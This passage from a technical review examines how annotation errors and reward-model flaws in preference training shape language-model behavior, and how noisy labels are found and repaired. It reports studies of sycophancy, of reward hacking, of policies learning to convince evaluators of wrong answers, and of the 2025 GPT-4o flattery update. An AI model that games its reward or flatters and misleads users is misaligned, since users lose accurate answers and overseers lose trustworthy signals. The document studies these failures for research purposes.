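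## How reward errors become model behavior

Policy training makes a reward model's errors matter more. The reward model may score a randomly chosen response too high or too low. But the policy learns to produce the highest-scoring responses, and some of those score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

### Why the top-scoring response is usually overrated

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose *n* is 16 and each score is the response's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning score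 about 2.5 points above average. Quality and error each contribute about 1.25 of those points, so the winner's true quality is above average by only half as much as its score is.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case, with scores and quality measured from their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

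If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of quality, the winner's score is 3.9 points above average, but its quality is only 0.8 points above average. Choosing from more responses still helps under this rule. With equal variation, the winner among 1,000 responses has a quality of 2.3 instead of 1.25.

Quality falls only with other kinds of error, such as consistently overrating one kind of bad response. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly but gives the highest score to the 1% that cite an invented study, which are 2 points worse than average. It would still rank about 98% of random pairs correctly. But at least one of these bad responses will appear in 15% of groups of 16, 47% of groups of 64 and 92% of groups of 256, and it will be chosen every time it appears. On average, the chosen response will be 1.2 points above average in groups of 16, 0.3 points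 above in groups of 64 and 1.6 points below in groups of 256.

If the reward model had instead given its lowest score to 1% of the good responses, the program would have picked another good one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that overrating accounts for most of the cases in a well-known list of systems that exploited their rewards. They studied sequential decision tasks, not language models.

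### Over-optimization curves

Over-optimization means raising a reward model's score so far that true quality falls. To measure it, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the source of true scores. It labeled 100,000 pairs, and they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimized against these smaller models and tracked the true score *R*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b\log d)$$

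Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants *a* and *b*, which differ between the two formulas, describe the initial gain and how quickly the errors overtake it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

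Larger reward models and more data led to higher true scores. Penalizing drift in reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Every label in this experiment was correct, because the response with the higher true score was always labeled as better. Over-optimization can happen without any annotation errors if the reward model is too small or has too little data. A developer who sees quality fall during training can't conclude from that alone that the annotators did poor work.

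Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true score.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues derived an upper limit on the improvement that *M* comparisons can support when the KL divergence is at most *K*:

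$$\text{improvement} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise the limit and risks over-optimization. More data raises the limit slowly. With *p* at 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 38%. The limit is the same for perfect and noisy labels, but the improvement that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee depends on how noisy the labels are.

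### Do annotators reward agreement?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim. It is the best-studied behavior that researchers have tried to trace to annotators.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though people also favored truthful responses. No single feature made more than about a 6-percentage-point difference to the probability that people preferred a response.

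Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore classified users' claims by whether they were valid. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was, then calculated how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
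|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Most of the preference for agreement in Anthropic's data may therefore be legitimate. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging replies to their own prompts, while Community Alignment sampled annotators in five countries to study differences in values. These two datasets also differ in prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't show that the choice of annotators caused the difference.

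### How a weak preference becomes a strong habit

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. The Bradley–Terry formula converts 59% into a score gap of 0.36. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how optimization acts on such a gap. The policy that best meets the usual training goal multiplies each response's starting probability by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty.

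Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.36 points more than every correction. The best policy then agrees 26% of the time with β at 1, and 90% of the time with β at 0.1. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 would agree 27% of the time. A modest bias in the labels can therefore have a large effect on behavior, but the size of the effect depends on the starting model and the training settings. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and other features of a response also affect its score.

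Shapira and colleagues also show that counting how often annotators prefer agreement isn't enough to predict the gap. Suppose annotators favor agreement by 55% to 45% on nine pairs out of ten, and favor the correction by 99% to 1% on the tenth. The average reward still favors correction, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns the 99-to-1 split into a very large reward gap.

The researchers tested real reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-*n* sampling produced more agreement as *n* increased, and on the rest it produced less. This is good evidence that the reward drives the behavior. But the researchers used existing public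 reward models and didn't examine the labels used to train them, so the results don't show that annotators caused the reward gap.

Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed results with the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic trained on both human and AI labels. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored a persuasive response that confirmed the user's mistake above a helpful correction 45% of the time. Using this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced one form of sycophancy, repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but the same behavior became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The two tests began with different models, which may explain part of the difference.

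### Changing only the judge's instructions

The most direct causal test used a language model as the annotator. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write one grading rubric for each quality and another for its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The request to Claude Opus didn't mention sycophancy, but its rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

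After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favor the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups was positive for all 20 qualities, and it grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

This shows that the instructions given to an AI annotator can change a policy's behavior, but not how often they do. The researchers chose qualities likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions. The 2.95-point gap also combines the effects of both rubrics, so it is larger than the 2-point difference from the neutral judge.

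### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known real case involved ratings from users rather than labels from paid annotators. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

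A small change in the weights of reward signals can reverse which behavior training encourages. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and users' ratings add 3. If the ratings get 20% of the weight and the primary signal gets the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. At 30%, it raises the reward by 0.2 points, so training encourages flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. The trial had the same weakness as the training signal because both measured whether users liked the answers.

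The account is strong evidence that the update changed the model's behavior, but weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part" and didn't publish a version of the model trained without the ratings. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic rewards than independent annotators, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. This explanation would fit the case, but they present it as a conjecture.

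### Persuasive wrong answers

If annotators can't tell whether an answer is correct, training might make the policy more convincing instead of more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a question or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output before and after reinforcement learning:

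| Task and reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. After training, they defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems in the original study's code. The reward models for the question task never received the passage. The policy received only a short piece of it, and in 86–88% of cases that piece left out the information needed to answer. A policy trained under those conditions can't learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues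 gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and they didn't repeat the study with people.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how rushed annotators affect training, because the people with time limits only judged the finished models. People without a time limit supplied the training labels for the task-specific reward model, and the programming reward used no human labels. The results are better evidence about what happens when a reward can't detect wrong answers. To test the effect of time pressure, researchers would need to train one policy on rushed labels and another on careful labels for the same pairs.

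### Length and overused words

There is fairly strong evidence that models write longer answers when the reward favors length. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that reward correlated strongly with length and that reinforcement learning consistently produced longer outputs. For DPO and similar methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on length. It also found that correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization.

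How much of this comes from annotators is less clear. They can teach a reward model to score longer responses higher, but *Aligning to Illusions* suggests, through its label-swapping experiment, that some of the preference for length comes from the model or its training.

Chatbots overuse words such as "delve", possibly because annotators choose text that contains them, or possibly because the words were already common in the examples that the models learned to imitate. Counting these words in preferred responses doesn't show which explanation is right, because longer responses contain more of almost every word. Better evidence for the annotators' influence would be that a word became more frequent during preference training, and that people chose a text containing it over an otherwise identical one.

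### Wrong answers in automatically checked training

Some training replaces the reward model with a program that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied what happens when the reference answers are wrong. They found that at least 16% of the answers were right in one dataset that was supposed to contain only incorrect ones. Earlier studies had reported that models learned almost as well from such data as from correct answers.

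After removing those, they trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on 12,769 problems whose answers were all wrong. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on math tests than a model trained on clean data. Its scores were about the same as, or slightly worse than, those of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With 10% of the answers wrong, the drop on one test was 1.5 points.

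A wrong reference answer affects training differently from a flipped preference label. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a problem. Eight are right, four contain the same mistake, and four contain other mistakes. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reference answer contains the shared mistake, the four answers with that mistake get an advantage of +1.73, and the other 12, including all the right ones, get −0.58. Training then makes the mistake more likely. If the reference is an answer the policy never gives, all 16 get a reward of 0 and the problem provides no training signal.

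All the policy's responses to that problem are therefore graded against the same reference answer, with no reward model to average out the error across similar cases. But most wrong references don't teach the opposite of the truth. A reward model would learn to favor worse responses if every preference label were reversed, whereas the math model mainly missed out on the benefit of training when every reference answer was wrong. The 8.5 to 10 points are therefore not an estimate of the harm from preference errors.

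Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors. They checked 600 examples from a dataset of questions and database queries and found that 372 needed correction. Five models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### Separating labels from other causes

A behavior that appears after preference training may have begun earlier. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning started, so the model's original training text and supervised examples probably contributed. The prompts used in policy training also affect behavior. Bai and colleagues' model refused too often after training on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and they reduced these refusals by adding more helpfulness prompts.

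The training algorithm can also change the result when the reward stays the same. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately bad reward to train models that read images and text. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A larger model then judged how many responses exploited the reward. In models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the rate was 48–53% with the GRPO algorithm and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67% in the smallest model to 46% in the largest.

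In other runs, Yao and colleagues found that failures were often more common among responses whose reward had risen during training. They conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures instead of only preserving old ones. Their measure doesn't show whether the earlier response to the same prompt had also failed, so it only partly supports this conclusion.

Text placed before the prompt can change a model's behavior without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

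To isolate annotation, an experiment has to keep the prompts, starting model and algorithm the same and change only the labels or the instructions for producing them. These experiments come closest:

| Experiment | What changed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | Perfect labels or simulated random errors | Quality of the best of up to 8,192 responses | Similar growth with more data |
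| Nishimori and colleagues | Up to 40% of labels flipped at random | Win rate of a DPO policy | About 5 points lower on both datasets |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | An AI judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement by a trained policy | 2.95-point gap |
| Zhu and Kang | Original or corrected database examples | Accuracy of a trained policy | 5–12% lower with the original examples |

None of them compared preference labels from different groups of people, such as rested and tired annotators. By contrast, the studies of Claude 2, the GPT-4o update and persuasive answers compared models that differed in more than the labels they were trained on.

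### When "learned values" is a fair description

A policy can learn a narrow habit that looks like a value. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That result alone could reflect a learned reaction to being challenged. It would be fairer to say that the model valued agreement if it still gave in when the topic, wording and kind of pressure changed, including in situations unlike those in training.

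Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five early assistants across four kinds of task. In some cases, an assistant could name a poem's author but still repeated the user's misattribution. This consistency is some evidence that the assistants had learned sycophancy as a general value. But best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning didn't move all forms of sycophancy in the same direction, which suggests several separate habits rather than a single value.

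The rubric experiment is a better test of whether a preference generalizes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained on prompts from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset, then tested on new messages from invented users about facts, morality, the users themselves, their work and the nature of AI. The difference between the rubrics carried over to these messages, but it was small, and every message was a single request designed to invite agreement. These results support describing the preference as a learned tendency to agree under pressure, but not yet as a general value.

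The same test messages also show why it is hard to identify the value the models learned. Without a profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% of the time with those who seemed open to it. The models could be favoring approval, avoiding conflict or imitating how people talk to someone stubborn. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the models tasks in which agreeing visibly causes a failure, such as when following a user's mistaken advice makes code fail its tests. A model that favors approval might still follow the advice when the user is watching, but correct the code when nobody will read its reply.

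## Finding and repairing bad labels

A developer who inherits a preference dataset can still look for labels that seem wrong, even though it is too late to rest the annotators or rewrite their guidelines. In one pair from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The preferred response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice. Most readers would spot that error, but the training set has 160,800 pairs, so developers mostly use models to find the suspect ones.

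### Ways to flag a suspect pair

The simplest method is to train reward models on the dataset and find the labels their scores contradict. Wang and colleagues, in *Secrets of RLHF*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset, shuffling the training order each time. For each pair, they averaged the score gap (the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's) across the ten models. The pair about studying had an average gap of −5.86. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on those labels. On the 500 validation pairs with the lowest average gaps, GPT-4 matched the human label only 16.4% of the time.

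They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those labels made them useful. Wrong labels could produce this result, but so could real disagreement. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers, 30% prefer short ones, and nobody makes a mistake. A reward model trained on all the labels will favor detail, so the minority's labels will get negative gaps. A model trained on only those labels will favor short answers and match 30% of the validation labels.

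Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, use the size of the gap between the two scores and ignore its sign. Their method drops pairs with close scores but would keep the pair about studying, because its scores are far apart. It therefore serves a different purpose from a search for wrong labels.

A reward model trained on a dataset can learn the dataset's systematic errors, so another option is to use a committee of public reward models. Each model that scores the rejected response higher counts as a vote against the label. A developer can also ask a language model to score both responses and flag the pair if the rejected one scores higher. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) estimates that checking Anthropic's dataset this way with GPT-4o costs about $350. Checking it with a committee of six reward models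 takes less than six hours on four GPUs.

Fresh human labels are the most direct check. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per label that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports, three new labels for every training pair would cost $48,000 to $338,000. Three labels are also too few to settle a contested preference. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the share of people who prefer one response to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels when opinion is fairly evenly split, depending on the confidence required. It makes more sense to have people relabel only a sample, or the pairs that models flag. *CleanRM* (2026) takes a related approach, training a reward model on a lot of noisy feedback and a little clean feedback.

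### Eight reward models and 160 relabeled pairs

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used a committee of eight reward models to audit Anthropic's dataset. The table shows how many of them agreed with the human label, as a percentage of pairs:

| Models that agreed | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
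| None | 6.8 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2 | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6 | 38.7 | 37.2 |
| All 8 | 42.4 | 22.3 | 37.1 |

Labels with low or no support, the first two rows, make up 25.8% of the total. To find out why, three people relabeled 160 pairs, 40 from each row. They could choose either response or say that both were good or both were bad, and they explained each choice. As in the original project, they had no strict definitions of "helpful" and "harmless". They agreed with the original label more often when more of the models did, so the votes contain information about label quality. But agreement among the three people was only fair to moderate.

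Yeh and colleagues then sorted the problem pairs by cause. The table gives the percentage of each group with each cause:

| Source of unreliability | All eight models and the new majority opposed the label | New majority called both responses bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labeling mistake | 64 | 0 | 2 |
| Highly subjective question | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Different criteria | 6 | 25 | 29 |
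| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6 | 0 | 37 |
| Both responses harmful | 9 | 39 | 0 |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9 | 36 | 4 |

The 64% applies only to pairs where all eight models and the new majority opposed the original label (at most 40 of the 160), not to the whole 25.8%. Even if it held for every pair whose label all eight models opposed, those mistakes would make up only about 4.6% of the dataset. There are probably more mistakes among the pairs whose labels some models supported, but the audit doesn't estimate how many.

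Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, found an average label error rate of 6.16% in 11 datasets for training harmless models. The labels marked comments and conversations as safe or unsafe, so the study doesn't measure the error rate for preference labels.

Very few of the disagreements among the new annotators came from clear mistakes. In one subjective pair, a visitor to San Diego asks for more things to do. The preferred response suggests Legoland and the zoo and the other suggests shopping and craft beer, so reversing the label wouldn't correct anything.

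### Removing, flipping and down-weighting

Once a method has flagged a pair, the developer can remove it, flip its label, reduce its influence or pay for new labels. The best choice depends partly on how often the flags are right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a method flags 250, of which 150 are wrong. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 750 labels, 50 of them wrong. Flipping them keeps all 1,000 but leaves 150 wrong, made up of the 50 the method missed and 100 that were correct before they were flipped.

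If the remaining errors are random, a label's value for detecting a weak preference is proportional to (1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the error rate. The original data are worth 360 error-free labels, compared with 490 after flipping the flagged labels and 563 after removing them. But if the method flags 200 labels and 180 of them are wrong, flipping is better than removal, leaving data worth 846 error-free labels rather than 722.

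The accuracy of flags varies a lot. People agreed with 92% of the labels that *Skywork-Reward-V2* flipped using a filter built on human-verified data. When the filter was an older reward model, they agreed with 57%, barely better than flipping labels at random.

Down-weighting multiplies a pair's loss by a number below 1. A soft label instead divides the preference between the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p)$$

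Here *p* is the model's probability for the labeled winner, and α is the share of the label given to the other response. With α at 0.1, the best score gap is 2.2 points. At 0.5, the best gap is zero, so the pair trains the model to score both responses equally. That suits a real tie. For a suspected mistake, it is better to give the pair zero weight, which removes its influence. *PLC-DPO* corrects labels during training, so it doesn't require choosing a treatment for each pair in advance.

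Wang and colleagues tested two of these treatments by training policies on the repaired data and having GPT-4 compare them with ordinary training. Flipping the 10% of labels with the lowest gaps won 66% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost 10%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, each side won 20%. Combining soft labels with a larger required gap for stronger preferences won 69% and lost 7% on harmlessness, and won 24% and lost 16% on helpfulness.

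Yeh and colleagues treated each cause differently. They flipped labels that none of the eight models supported, removed harmlessness pairs with one to three supporting votes, and kept everything else. A Llama-3 8B policy trained with DPO on the resulting data earned an average reward of 7.32 from a separate reward model, compared with 5.30 for one trained on the original data. Treating the causes separately did no better than flipping every label with fewer than four supporting votes, which scored 7.40. Removing those pairs instead scored 7.14.

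Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was apparently tested on a test set from its own version of the data. Removing or reversing disputed labels makes a test set easier to predict, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

### Comparing thirteen methods

*Clean First, Align Later* introduces PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For the main test, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3 8B on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. A reward model outside the committee scored the resulting policies. The table shows the average reward for nine methods and for the original data:

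| Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
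| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Score gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Score gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep only complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removal after a majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. But cleaning can also make a model worse by this measure. Flipping by the same vote halved the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF, and removal by a single judge, GPT-4o, lowered it on HelpSteer2.

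Yeh and Li argue that flipping labels fixes only mislabeled pairs, while removal also removes pairs with other problems. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions and requests for product descriptions without any product data. Some of the flagged pairs had correct labels. They also found that GPT-4o and the committee mostly differed on pairs with responses of similar quality. If both responses are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and will often keep the pair by chance.

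This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all of the PKU-SafeRLHF results. A unanimous vote removes only pairs that a majority vote would also remove, yet it cut the reward to 3.27 while the majority vote raised it to 8.48. The unanimous vote flipped no labels, so flipping can't be the whole reason for the low scores. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether some of the low scores were due to chance.

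Some of the gain also comes from something other than repairing labels. The last method in the table keeps only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, without using the labels, yet it improved the results on Anthropic's dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, a comparison that would have shown how much of the benefit came from the committee's choices.

Majority removal was also less consistent with other models. It lowered the average reward in 5 of 16 combinations of dataset and base model outside the main test, and in 2 of 28 combinations with other training algorithms, including a drop from 6.92 to 4.31 on HelpSteer2 with CPO. But it raised the reward on all four datasets with robust DPO, so cleaning can still help when the loss allows for label errors.

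PrefCleanBench also reports how often GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's response at least as good as the original model's. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models that tie 30% of the time would each score 65%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, majority flipping scored 55% even though it halved the average reward.

### When similar models judge the labels and the results

The larger problem is that reward models and language models selected which labels to change and then evaluated whether the changes helped. Suppose a short answer is better, but 58% of annotators pick a long one and the committee also scores the long one higher. Removing the labels that conflict with the committee's scores deletes the 42% that were right and leaves only wrong ones. A policy trained on the remaining labels will write longer answers, and a grader with the same bias will score them higher.

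The models in these studies had a lot in common. At least five of the eight in the 2024 audit had trained partly on the Anthropic dataset they were auditing. Their disagreement with a label is therefore stronger evidence of an error, because they had trained to agree with labels like it, but they are also likely to miss biases shared across the dataset's labels. Six had trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, and GPT-4o then judged the policy trained on the cleaned data. Yeh and Li checked their results with two other graders, which mostly ranked majority removal best. But one came from the same model series as a committee member, and on UltraFeedback it scored the uncleaned data above every cleaning method.

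A committee chosen from the top of a leaderboard may lack variety. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on the same dataset often relied on superficial features more than people did. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models also inherit biases from their base models, and that these biases persisted when reward models with different bases had identical training data. A varied committee therefore needs different base models as well as different training data.

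Even "clean" reference labels can come from models. For one of its comparisons, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) took 512 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and flipped the labels that three language models all judged wrong. This probably fixes many obvious mistakes, but it can't correct a bias that people and all three models share.

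Tests on human choices are more independent. *WorldPM* (2025) used upvotes on forum replies as preferences and removed pairs when a large reward model disagreed with the votes. With Quora data, filtering raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4%, but accuracy at predicting human preferences on another benchmark rose only from 60.2% to 62.2%. With data from StackExchange, which has stricter moderation, the gains were 0.5 and 0.7 points.

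Models trained only on the removed StackExchange pairs learned almost the opposite preferences. *WorldPM* concludes that filtering copies the reward model's own standard, and that apparent contradictions in forum data are better treated as real preferences. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is less convincing for Quora, where removing the contradictions made the model slightly better at predicting people's choices.

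PrefCleanBench's human check covered 50 comparisons. It tested whether GPT-4o's judgments of the policies matched people's, but did not test whether the flagged labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't measure how many errors each method missed or how many good labels it removed.

Some developers now use a dataset's prompts without its preference labels. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained a model on 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, with a Skywork reward model supplying all the rewards. This avoids the original annotators' mistakes, but it leaves no human labels in that stage to check the reward model against.

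### Disputed labels that may be worth keeping

A committee can also treat a minority's preferences as errors. If 80% of annotators prefer one response and the developer removes the other 20% of labels, the implied score gap grows from 1.39 points to infinity. Flipping those labels has the same effect, and either change erases the record of disagreement.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, do the reverse of ordinary cleaning. They trained reward models for seven countries on data from PRISM and kept only the pairs on which a general reward model contradicted the annotator. Between a third and a half of the pairs remained. To limit the influence of extreme cases, they gave each pair the weight

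$$W = \min\left(e^{(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

where *r* is the general model's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair counts for 0.37 if the general model puts the rejected response 1 point ahead, and 0.05 if it puts it 3 points ahead.

The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries for one of the two reward models they used:

| Training data | All test pairs | Disputed test pairs |
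|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the country | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Disputed pairs only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Disputed pairs only, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Oh and colleagues treat the disputed pairs as a sign of distinctive cultural preferences, while accepting that some may be annotator errors. We can't tell which they are from the 63.0%. Every disputed label contradicts the general model, so a reward model could do well on them by learning to reverse its scores, even if the labels were all random mistakes. Better evidence would be that other people from the same country made the same choice, or that the same person made it again.

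### Records that make an audit possible

Auditors should relabel a random sample of both flagged and unflagged pairs, because they can't tell how many errors the method missed by checking only the flagged ones. The new annotators shouldn't see the old label or the models' votes. An error rate estimated from 40 pairs can have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 5 for 400 pairs.

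New labels can show that an old one was unusual, but finding out why takes records from the original project. Few public datasets keep all of them:

| Record | What it helps to explain | Availability in public data |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual label | Whether one person erred or opinion was divided | MultiPref has four per pair |
| Annotator identities | Whether a few people gave most of the disputed labels | In MultiPref and PRISM, but not HelpSteer2 |
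| Ties and "both are bad" | Whether annotators had to make a forced choice | MultiPref records ties |
| Times and session lengths | Whether labels got worse late in a session | Usually missing from preference data |
| Guidelines and their versions | Whether a label followed the rules in force at the time | Community Alignment publishes its instructions, but a version for each label is rare |
| Planned repeats | Whether people give the same answer again | PRISM has some repeats, but only by accident |

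MultiPref covers the first three records, so researchers have often used it to study annotators. PRISM links ratings to participants' survey answers, but people mostly rated responses in their own conversations, so two people rarely rated the same pair. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference could reject both responses, but the dataset excludes those samples and the most contested ones.

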